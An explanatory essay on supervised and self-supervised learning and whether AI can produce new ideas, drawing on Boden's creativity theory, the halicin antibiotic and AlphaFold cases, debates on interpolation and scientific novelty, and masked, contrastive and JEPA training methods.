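# Supervised and self-supervised learning, and whether AI can produce anything new

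## What are the two kinds of learning, and what counts as a new output?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The resulting program is called a model. Two of the main ways to train a model are supervised learning and self-supervised learning, which differ in where the right answers come from.

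Supervised learning trains a model to predict labels. A label is the correct answer for a training example, as determined by a person or a measurement. For instance, a skin-cancer model learns from photographs of moles, each labeled "benign" or "malignant" based on a biopsy.

Self-supervised learning trains a model to predict one part or version of the data from another, so nobody has to label the data. For instance, a language model gets the opening words of a web page and predicts the next word, which is already on the page.

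Most current language models start from self-supervised learning (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Supervised and self-supervised learning both fit a model to existing data, and many people conclude from this that AI can only reproduce what already exists. Whether they are right depends partly on how the fitting works and partly on what "new" means.

### How a model fits its data

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open language models, the largest of which has about 379 billion parameters. An input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, enters the function as a list of numbers. The function processes these numbers in layers of arithmetic, and each layer holds a representation, which is an internal numerical description of the input. The final output is a set of probabilities, such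 as 80% for "malignant" or 3% for the word "river".

Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are worthless. Training needs a number to make smaller, and that number is the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from their targets. Where the predictions are probabilities, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $x_i$ for an input and $y_i$ for its target. An example whose right answer got a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One whose right answer got 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most.

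Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing how a tiny change in each parameter would alter it, then moving all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. A training run repeats this many thousands of times, on one batch of examples after another. The procedure is the same whether $y_i$ is a biopsy result or the next word of a web page.

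A low loss on the training examples doesn't show that a model will do well on new ones. A lookup table that stored every mole photograph in the training data with its biopsy result would have a loss of zero, but it would have no answer for the next patient. The table is an extreme case of memorisation, which means storing training examples so that the model can reproduce them exactly or almost exactly. Developers want generalisation, which is good performance on cases outside the training data. Theorists usually treat the training examples as random draws from a training distribution, the pattern of probabilities behind them, and ask how well the model does on new draws. The training examples alone can't determine this, because countless functions fit them equally well but give different outputs for other inputs. A model's inductive bias is whatever in its design or training makes it more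 likely to learn some of those functions than others.

It can be hard to tell memorisation from generalisation in a real language model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report searching the training data of their open models for questions from the tests they planned to use, and finding some complete test sets. Removing the leaked questions lowered the scores on some tests, possibly because the model could no longer rely on memorised answers, or because it had lost useful practice material. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked in full, the model did better after the removal, perhaps because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. Finding a text in the training data therefore does not show that the model relied on it.

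Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop does not access the training data, and anything the model has retained from that data is stored in its parameters.

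A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. The model raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" 70%, "sofa" 20% and "moon" 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2 about 52%, 28% and 20%. Higher temperatures make the text more varied but also increase the risk of incoherence, according to *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025).

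### How developers make a language model

The first and longest stage is pretraining, which is self-supervised. The K2 Team trained their largest model to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Some of this data came from software pipelines rather than human writers, and these pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of the family's pretraining data. A second round, mid-training, kept the same objective and used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

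A language model that has had only this kind of training is a base model. It continues text, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that it treats an instruction as one more text to complete. If a prompt tells it to name three rivers in France, it may well continue with two more quiz questions instead of answering.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, using the same kind of loss as before. The example answer is now the label, and it need not come from a person. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million examples for one of the Olmo 3 models, and other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated many of the worked answers.

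After that usually comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries outputs, receives a score and becomes more likely to produce the high-scoring ones. The score has to come from an evaluator, meaning any check on an output's quality that lies outside the generator. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program. The learned judge is typically a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers train it by supervised learning, with people's choices as the labels. The program might run a unit test on a piece of code or compare a final answer with the known one. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without building a separate judge.)

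The order of the training stages varies. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs, then reinforcement learning. For their largest model, the K2 Team instead trained five separate specialists by reinforcement learning, merged them, and then used supervised fine-tuning to fix the remaining gaps. Companies with closed models disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, followed by "post-training and fine-tuning", and adds that paid workers help by choosing between answers.

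A model's training therefore rarely fits just one kind of learning. Most of the training time for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was self-supervised, with pretraining and its extensions taking about 47 days and everything afterwards about nine. It is harder to say how much each kind of learning contributed to the model's abilities. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, the model scored 66.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 70.7% after training on preference pairs and 78.1% after its longest run of reinforcement learning.

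The stages also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into mid-training, well before the official supervised stage. In a comparison of two runs of equal length, including this material raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. A base model described as "purely self-supervised" may therefore have already been trained on many example answers.

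### What "new" can mean

In the weakest sense, an output is new if nobody has written that string of words before, and such strings are easy to produce. A vocabulary of 250,624 tokens allows about $10^{54}$ different strings of ten tokens. The K2 Team trained four of their models on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which contains at most 22 trillion of those strings. A program that picks ten tokens at random will therefore practically always produce a string that isn't in the corpus, but that string will almost always be gibberish.

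New grammatical sentences are also easy to produce. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex who wrote about creativity and computers for decades, made up a sentence that puts deckchairs on a mountain top "three miles from the artificial flowers". Probably nobody had written it before, but in *Precis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) denies that it is creative, because any competent speaker can produce such sentences endlessly by following the ordinary rules of English.

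Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, calls an idea or artifact creative if it is "new, surprising, and valuable", and distinguishes two kinds of newness. An idea is P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative if, so far as anyone knows, no one has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is P-creative because the girl came up with it herself, but it isn't H-creative because Shakespeare had the idea first.

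An idea is new to an AI system, roughly, if the system did not get it from its training data. The phrase "ravelled sleeve" is not new to a model that has trained on *Macbeth*. Outsiders can at least search the training data of Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, which is public, but they can't search Claude's. It is even harder to establish that an idea is new in history, whether a person or a machine produced it, because historians keep finding that someone else had a famous idea earlier.

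Boden also sorts creative ideas by how they come about. Combinational novelty joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory novelty comes from searching within an accepted framework, or "conceptual space", as when a poet writes a new limerick that follows the form's rules. Transformational novelty changes the framework. Nineteenth-century chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that assumption and proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

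Boden (2009) admits in *Computer Models of Creativity* that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred. Any rule change, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental, and competent judges may well disagree.

Combination and exploration can also produce valuable work. Boden (1994), in *Creativity*, describes Mozart as exploring existing musical forms more than transforming them, and holds that most scientists likewise work within a theory they inherited. A machine that could only combine and explore would still be doing the kind of work most professionals do.

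The remaining criterion is value. Boden compares random combination to shaking marbles in a bag, where the result is worth keeping only if some intelligible link connects the pieces. This is why Boden thought in 2009, contrary to the common assumption, that combination was the hardest of the three kinds for a computer to do well. A computer can easily produce combinations, but picking out the interesting ones takes something like an adult's stock of knowledge, which no AI system had at the time. Pretraining on trillions of tokens has since given models a very large stock of knowledge, but that alone does not guarantee that they will choose well.

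People in different cultures and decades also value different things, and many disagreements about creativity are really about value. But in some fields, such as molecular design, people can state what they want clearly enough for a program to check it.

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought the machine was limited by its instructions, and the modern version of her claim is that a model is limited by its data. Nobody denies that language models write new strings, and Boden treats whether a machine could "really" be creative, however well it performed, as a separate philosophical question. The dispute is about whether models can produce good ideas that are new to the system or new in history. Sceptics hold that training rewards a model for matching past examples,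 so anything worthwhile in its output was already in the data. Their opponents hold that a model which predicts well has learned regularities that extend beyond its examples, and that these can yield ideas nobody had before, with or without an evaluator to sort the results.

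## Can a model fitted to labelled past data discover anything?

The sceptics' view is easiest to test in supervised learning, because the labels contain all the answers a model has to match. Anyone with the training set can check whether a correct output was already among the labels. The labels also fix in advance what kind of answer the model can give, and much of the argument about discovery is about how serious that restriction is.

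### What the labels fix

The loss that training makes smaller is an average over the $N$ labelled examples. For any measure $\ell$ of how bad a single prediction is, it has the form

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Developers care more about the true risk, which is the average loss over every case the training distribution could produce, but nobody can compute it because most of those cases have no labels. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and measure the loss on those. A low loss there is good evidence of generalisation, provided that future cases resemble the ones they held back.

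When the labels are categories, $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, $-\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k \log p_k$, where $K$ is the number of categories and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to category $k$. The number $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the others, so the loss is just $-\log$ of the labelled category's probability. Suppose a biopsy found a mole malignant and the model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.7. The loss is $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.357. If more training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.105. If the model gives a second malignant mole a probability of only 0.2, the loss for that mole is 1.609. The average over the two moles is 0.857, nearly all of it from the second, so the next training step mostly corrects the second. The loss measures correctness only against the label, so a mistaken or prejudiced label affects the parameters as much as a sound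 one.

The last layer of a classifier computes one score $z_k$ for each category and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The developer sets the number of categories, $K$, before training starts, and for every input the model spreads a total probability of one over those $K$ categories. If the categories are "benign" and "malignant", the model will divide the probability between them even when the input is a photograph of a bicycle or of a skin disease that no doctor has described. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) calls the categories in the training labels "seen classes" and defines a novelty score, which measures how far an input is from the nearest of them. A developer can use such a score to flag the bicycle as unfamiliar, but the classifier still has no category for it.

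A mole classifier therefore can't add a new disease to its list. But it can label a mole malignant before any doctor has examined it, and that may be true and not yet known to anyone. This gives one patient a diagnosis, and the same operation applied to molecules can find a drug.

### Halicin and AlphaFold

*A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would stop the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from growing. The researchers made the labels themselves by testing 2,560 samples from a library of approved drugs and a collection of natural products. They labelled a molecule a hit if it cut growth by at least 80%. Removing duplicates left 2,335 molecules for training.

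Stokes and colleagues' network treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. Each bond starts with a short numerical description of its surroundings. The network repeatedly updates each description using those of its neighbours, so that after several rounds each one covers a larger piece of the molecule. It then combines the descriptions into a single list of numbers, to which they added some standard computed chemical properties. On molecules held out of training, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.896, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If you pick one hit and one non-hit at random, the model gives the hit a higher score about 90% of the time.

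The researchers then scored the molecules in the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of 6,111 compounds at various stages of investigation for human diseases, leaving out any that were in the training set. They tested the molecules with the highest and lowest scores in the laboratory. Later they ran similar tests on two other libraries, retraining the model on the new results each time.

| Molecules tested | Number tested | Number active |
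|---|---|---|
| Original training screen | 2,560 | 120 |
| Drug Repurposing Hub, highest scores | 99 | 51 |
| Drug Repurposing Hub, lowest scores | 63 | 2 |
| WuXi anti-tuberculosis library, highest scores | 200 | 0 |
| WuXi anti-tuberculosis library, lowest scores | 100 | 0 |
| ZINC15 database, high scores and unlike known antibiotics | 23 | 8 |

(The last row counts a molecule as active if it slowed the growth of at least one of five bacterial species, so its hit rate isn't strictly comparable with the others.)

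Halicin was one of the 51. It was already known as SU3327, and other researchers were investigating it as a diabetes treatment. The model ranked it 89th, so a team that could test only the top fifty molecules would have missed it. Stokes and colleagues chose it from the 51 because it was still in development, looked unlike the training molecules and had low predicted toxicity.

Halicin worked well in mice. One group had wounds infected with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the usual antibiotics, and after a day of treatment five of the six mice had no detectable bacteria. In another group, halicin cleared *Clostridioides difficile* from all four mice within 96 hours, faster than metronidazole, a standard treatment. Stokes and colleagues could not tell from the model's score why halicin works, so they ran laboratory experiments, which suggested that it breaks down the difference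 in acidity across the bacterial membrane.

Chemists often compare molecules by Tanimoto similarity, which runs from 0 for no shared structural features to 1 for a full match. Halicin's closest relative in the training set scored about 0.37, and the closest antibiotic, metronidazole, about 0.21. These low scores suggest that halicin was fairly new in structure, but *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that it shares a nitro group with metronidazole and nitrofurantoin, another existing antibiotic. A chemist might have thought of trying it. Still, the labels contained no entry for halicin, and the discovery was that this molecule kills these bacteria.

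Researchers have continued to study halicin. *In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans* (2024) tested the drug in worms infected with the hospital superbug MRSA, and noted that its effect on resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* had been "far from ideal". A February 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, presented halicin as one of several antibiotic candidates that researchers had found with AI and confirmed in the laboratory. The method no longer looks unusual, but conventional models still often fail on unfamiliar structures, according to *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* (October 2026).

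AlphaFold is a different case because its labels are shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds in three dimensions, and finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Biologists had done this for about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network from the company DeepMind that learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, released no later than 30 April 2018. The input is a protein's sequence along with the sequences of related proteins, and the output is a position for every heavy atom. The loss measures how far the predicted positions are from those found by experiment. Because positions are numbers and not entries on a list, the network can output a shape that is not in the training data.

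The main test was CASP14, a 2020 competition to predict the structures of proteins that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, AlphaFold's median error along the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives an error of about 1.5 ångströms over 96 targets. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains from structures released after the training cut-off, excluding any with a close relative in the training set, and the median error was 1.46 ångströms. So the model was not just copying the fold of a similar protein.

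AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on evolutionary data. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, and these paired changes show up when you line up related sequences. With fewer than about 30 related sequences, accuracy drops substantially. The designers also built in some geometry. For example, the network considers amino acids three at a time when it updates its estimates for pairs, because the distances between any three points have to be consistent with each other.

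AlphaFold's training also went beyond supervised learning on measured structures. An early version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences that had no measured structure, and the final model drew three quarters of its training examples from these predictions. The model also learned to predict hidden pieces of related sequences, which is self-supervised learning. But Jumper and colleagues report that supervised learning on the measured structures was enough for high accuracy, and that the other methods improved it further.

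AlphaFold's developers say it learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. That training objective is about as close to matching past data as one can get, yet AlphaFold predicted correct shapes for proteins whose shapes weren't in the data. The public AlphaFold database now offers more than 200 million predicted structures, according to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*. Counting them all as discoveries would be too generous, because experimenters have checked only a small fraction.

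### Is a new case inside or outside the data?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that, under a standard definition of extrapolation, models can extrapolate beyond their training examples. This contradicts a common geometric version of the sceptics' view, which holds that models can only interpolate between those examples.

Think of each input as a point. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, that is, every point

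$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i x_i \quad\text{with } \lambda_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1.$$

In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

In high dimensions, nearly every new point falls outside the convex hull of the earlier ones. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to zero if $N$ is below $2^{d/2}/d$, and to one if $N$ is above it. For 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points. For 784 it is about $10^{115}$, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization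 via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives, is that high-dimensional volume is concentrated near the boundary. The outer 5% of a disc's radius holds about 10% of its area, but in a 100-dimensional ball the same shell holds 99.4% of the volume. Almost every point is therefore near the edge, where it is unlikely to have others on all sides.

Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked three standard image collections. Because a network might interpolate in its own representation rather than in the raw pixels, they took a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, and looked at the 512 numbers it computes for each image. When they used ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With twenty numbers, 26% did, and with thirty,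 1% did.

Image classifiers do well on new images, even though those images are not weighted averages of old ones. Their success therefore can't depend on new cases lying between known cases in that sense, which refutes one version of the sceptics' claim.

But the paper refutes much less than its title might suggest. Brightening one pixel of a training photograph slightly beyond that pixel's highest value in the training set puts the photograph outside the hull, because an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, but nobody would call the result a new kind of picture. The theorem also covers only inputs. A digit classifier that "extrapolates" to a new handwritten 7 still outputs "7", a label that appears thousands of times in its training data.

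Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes even the geometry. The midpoint of an arc is between the two ends if you measure position along the arc, but it lies off the straight line that joins them, so it is outside their hull. A network's representation may be curved in the same way. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, then trained a second network to compress each 128-number representation and rebuild it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In that smaller space, the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

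Balestriero and colleagues had warned about this kind of move. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which is inside the hull of the others, and flattened them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. The flattened pictures lost the information about what was inside the hull and what was outside. It's unclear how to decide which space is the right one to measure in, but the two papers agree that being inside the hull is a poor guide to whether the model will be right. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples was a better guide.

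### What happens far from the data

In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a network to recognise breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue images from one Dutch hospital. They tested it on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. The AUC fell from 0.98 on new slides from the first hospital to 0.94 on slides from the second, so most of what the network had learned carried over.

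They also measured how far each image from the second hospital was from its nearest training images in the network's representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the ten nearest images, the median distance was 0.11 for images the network got right and 0.19 for those it got wrong. Even among the correct answers, the network's confidence fell steadily as distance increased. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that these models are least equipped to succeed on inputs unlike anything in the training data, which are the successes that would most impress a philosopher of science.

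This is partly circular, because training arranges the representation so that images with the same label end up close together. An image that the network classifies correctly will therefore tend to sit near training images, even if it would look strange to a pathologist. The distances are good for spotting doubtful answers, but they are weaker evidence that every correctly classified image was familiar.

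Finding something new requires moving away from the training data. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) describe the problem this creates for protein design in *Is novelty predictable?*. An engineer who wants, for example, an enzyme that works better than any known one won't find it by staying close to the training proteins. The engineer has to search farther away, where the model is least trustworthy, and trusting it too much there is likely to produce "rubbish".

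Searching makes the problem worse than ordinary testing would suggest, because a search selects high scores, including undeserved ones. Stokes and colleagues scored about 107 million molecules from ZINC15. If a model gave a high score to one inactive molecule in 100,000, a search of that size would turn up more than a thousand inactive molecules. Of the 23 molecules they tested from ZINC15, 15 were inactive. That is a good rate for drug discovery, where a failed test is cheap, but a terrible one for a system that acts on its predictions without testing them.

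Fannjiang and Listgarten discuss several remedies, and none of them removes the difficulty. One is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new designs. The trouble is that nobody knows what the designs will look like until the model exists, and heavy reweighting leaves the model with less data to learn from. Another is to build in knowledge that holds everywhere, such as physical symmetries, and this should help most far from the data because it didn't come from the data. (AlphaFold's triangles are an example.)

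A third remedy is to give each prediction a margin of error. Conformal prediction does this by producing a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. But the guarantee holds on average over many proteins, and doesn't apply to the particular protein the engineer wants to make without strong extra assumptions.

They also treat novelty as a matter of degree. A protein that melts at one degree higher than its relatives is slightly new, and one that catalyses a reaction no known protein can catalyse would be "radical novelty". In 2023 they thought that machine learning might already be close to reliable for modest novelty and that radical novelty was much more elusive. The WuXi result in the table fits this picture, but not perfectly. The molecules were chemically remote from the training set and none of the 300 worked, but the model's highest score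 for any of them was only about 0.37, compared with 0.97 in the Drug Repurposing Hub. The model was correctly giving low scores to molecules that didn't work. The test doesn't show whether it would have given a high score to a truly unfamiliar kind of antibiotic if the library had contained one.

### Can labels made from old concepts lead to new ones?

Some philosophers would accept everything so far and still say that halicin isn't a discovery of the important sort. "Stops *E. coli* from growing" was a familiar idea before anyone trained the model, and it was still the same idea afterwards. Ratti (2020), in *What Kind of Novelties Can Machine Learning Possibly Generate?*, makes this argument for molecular biology and genomics. Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained* (2025), sets out the three grades of novelty that Ratti distinguishes:

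- The weakest is a new biological model that joins an existing family of models, so that biologists explore the theory they already have in a new direction.
- The middle grade is a pattern in the data which suggests that the family itself needs changing, for instance because a mechanism works differently from what biologists thought.
- The strongest is a change in the background theory, meaning the concepts that biologists use to describe the phenomena in the first place.

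Ratti argues that machine learning can't reach the strongest grade. In supervised learning, the labels come from existing concepts. An algorithm can cluster data without labels, but biologists then have to use existing concepts to say what the clusters are. Ratti thinks the middle grade is possible in principle but doesn't happen in practice, because researchers use current theory to decide whether a surprising output is reliable, and so tend to dismiss outputs that conflict with it. That leaves the weakest grade, which Ratti still considers worth having because a machine can explore the hypotheses a theory allows more systematically than people do, and may correct for their biases.

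Florian Boge, in a 2022 paper that Champion also discusses, supports a related view with a different argument. A deep network can predict well without any of its internal numbers having a meaning, and it's usually unclear which features of the data it relies on. People can therefore discover that something is so without understanding why. To understand why, they need background knowledge that connects what the network has picked up to the phenomenon. That knowledge is missing where there's little theory, which is where a new concept would be most valuable. Boge allows that networks might prompt a radical change of concepts, but only if the "right set of geniuses" happens to be around to make the connection.

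Champion reduces the two positions to a common argument. The first premise is that strong novelty means a change in how we conceptualise phenomena, and the second is that a model won't bring about much such change if its designers used existing concepts to build it. Champion rejects the second premise and finds the first too narrow.

The main counterexample is a network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. Each location was labelled by whether an aftershock had happened there. The concept of an aftershock was already settled, but geophysicists lacked a good account of how aftershocks depend on the main shock. Champion reports that the best existing theoretical models had an AUC of 0.583, not much better than guessing, while the network reached 0.849. DeVries and colleagues then found that three physical quantities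 explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions, a different relationship from the one in the textbooks.

Champion doesn't need this case to show the power of deep networks in particular, and I wouldn't use it for that. If three quantities account for nearly everything the network does, a far simpler formula might have done about as well, and a baseline of 0.583 is easy to beat.

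 The argument only requires that a model built on familiar labels helped researchers to an unfamiliar account of the phenomenon.

A second case from Champion's paper uses even more ordinary labels: judges' decisions to detain or release defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model to predict these decisions using more than 50,000 arrests in a North Carolina county. Much of the model's predictive power came from the mug shots. To find out which features mattered, they generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the predicted chance of detention, and asked people with no special expertise to describe the difference. Two of the answers were that defendants who looked "well-groomed" or "heavy-faced" were more likely to be released. Known factors, including demographic and psychological traits studied in earlier research, explained only a modest part of the model's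 predictive power. Labels that recorded only judges' decisions therefore led to a hypothesis about judges that apparently nobody had proposed.

The second premise is therefore false as a general rule, but a narrower version of it holds. As the softmax formula shows, a classifier can't output a new concept, so Ratti is right that a supervised model can't state one by itself. But fitting a model to old labels can still lead people to a new concept. In both of Champion's cases, people found the new idea by examining the model's predictions and put it into words themselves.

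Ratti's reason for ruling out the middle grade is also doubtful. Researchers use theory to judge surprising results, but they have other ways too. Stokes and colleagues showed that halicin killed bacteria, and this was convincing before anyone had a theory of how it worked. Halicin didn't force biologists to revise a mechanism, so it isn't an example of the middle grade. But it does show that a surprising output can pass a test that doesn't depend on whether current theory can explain it.

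The first premise is largely a decision about what to call "strong". Changing a field's concepts is close to what Boden calls transformational novelty, and giving it a separate name is reasonable. But Ratti's grades don't measure importance. AlphaFold would rank low because it didn't change the concept of a protein structure, yet it made enormous progress on a problem that had been open for more than 50 years.

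Ratti gives machine learning more credit in more recent work with Pizzochero. They argue that the novelty lies in the mapping from inputs to outputs. A model may provide a mapping where no theory exists, provide one that rivals an existing theory, or merely make an existing mapping more reliable. They still hold that most correct outputs are closer to "accommodation", fitting evidence one has already used, than to predictions like the one Einstein's theory made about the bending of starlight. Their reason is that Einstein's theory also rested on principles that didn't come from the data, while the constraints on a machine-learning model are generic. This describes their tissue classifier well but AlphaFold less well, because AlphaFold's designers built knowledge of geometry and physics into the network.

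## How does self-supervised learning work without labels, and is it different in kind?

Ratti's argument against supervised learning was about its labels, which come from concepts people already have. Self-supervised learning doesn't use such labels, so whether the argument applies to it depends on where its training targets come from. The main methods get these targets in different ways.

### Predicting missing words

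Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The old bridge across the river collapsed during the storm", and each word is one token. The ten tokens yield nine training examples. In the first, the input is "The" and the target is "old". In the second, the input is "The old" and the target is "bridge". In the ninth, the input is everything before "storm", which is the target. The software produces these examples by copying the text and shifting the copy by one position. Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, points out that no annotator has to label anything.

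For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The model makes all nine predictions in one pass. If it gives "storm" a probability of 0.05 and "flood" 0.2, the last position adds 3.0 to the sum. "Flood" would also have made a good sentence, but the target is "storm" because that is the word the writer used.

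Masked prediction hides words anywhere in the text and lets the model use the words on both sides. With $M$ for the set of hidden positions, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave the example of "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna" in a post for Facebook AI (2021). To fill the blanks, a model has to learn that lions chase antelope in the savanna, while cats chase mice in kitchens. If the missing word could be either "lion" or "cheetah", the model can give both a high probability.

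That last step is hard to copy for images and video. A vocabulary is a finite list, but nobody can list every possible patch of a photograph or next frame of a video. Some methods have the model output the missing pixels and use squared error as the loss. If a hidden patch could equally well show a cat facing left or right, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, which is a blur.

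### Comparing pictures

Contrastive learning trains a model by comparing images rather than by predicting pixels. The software takes a photograph and makes two altered versions, for instance by cropping it in different places, shifting the colours or blurring it. These two versions are a positive pair, while a version of this photograph and a version of any other photograph in the batch are a negative pair. The model computes a representation for each version, and training makes the representations in a positive pair more alike than those in a negative pair.

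The usual loss is called InfoNCE. If $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the representations of the two versions of picture $i$, and there are $B$ pictures in the batch, a common form is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z_i, z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(s(z_i, z_j')/\tau)}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The constant $\tau$ is a temperature that flattens or sharpens the probabilities, as it does when a language model picks a word.

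For example, in a batch of four pictures with a temperature of 0.5, if the similarity is 0.9 for the positive pair and 0.1, 0 and −0.2 for the three negative pairs, the fraction is 0.68 and the loss is 0.39. If the positive pair had a similarity of only 0.1, the fraction would be 0.30 and the loss 1.21. The model is in effect choosing which of the four pictures came from the same photograph.

Contrastive learning needs many negatives, because one image can differ from another in a huge number of ways. Facebook AI's post called contrastive methods very inefficient to train for that reason. Some negatives are also misleading. If the batch contains images of two dogs, the loss pushes their representations apart even though both show the same kind of animal.

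### Predicting a representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a design LeCun proposed in 2022. It has three parts, which *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes. A context encoder computes a representation of the visible part of the input. A target encoder computes a representation of the hidden part. A predictor then tries to work out the second representation from the first. A simple version of the loss is

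$$L = \big\lVert g_\phi(f_\theta(x_{\text{visible}})) - f_{\bar\theta}(x_{\text{hidden}}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta$ is the context encoder, $f_{\bar\theta}$ the target encoder and $g_\phi$ the predictor.

The purpose is to avoid using the model's capacity on detail that *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) calls "unpredictable in principle". No model can predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the next second of a video. A JEPA can omit the leaves from its representation and still predict that the tree will be there.

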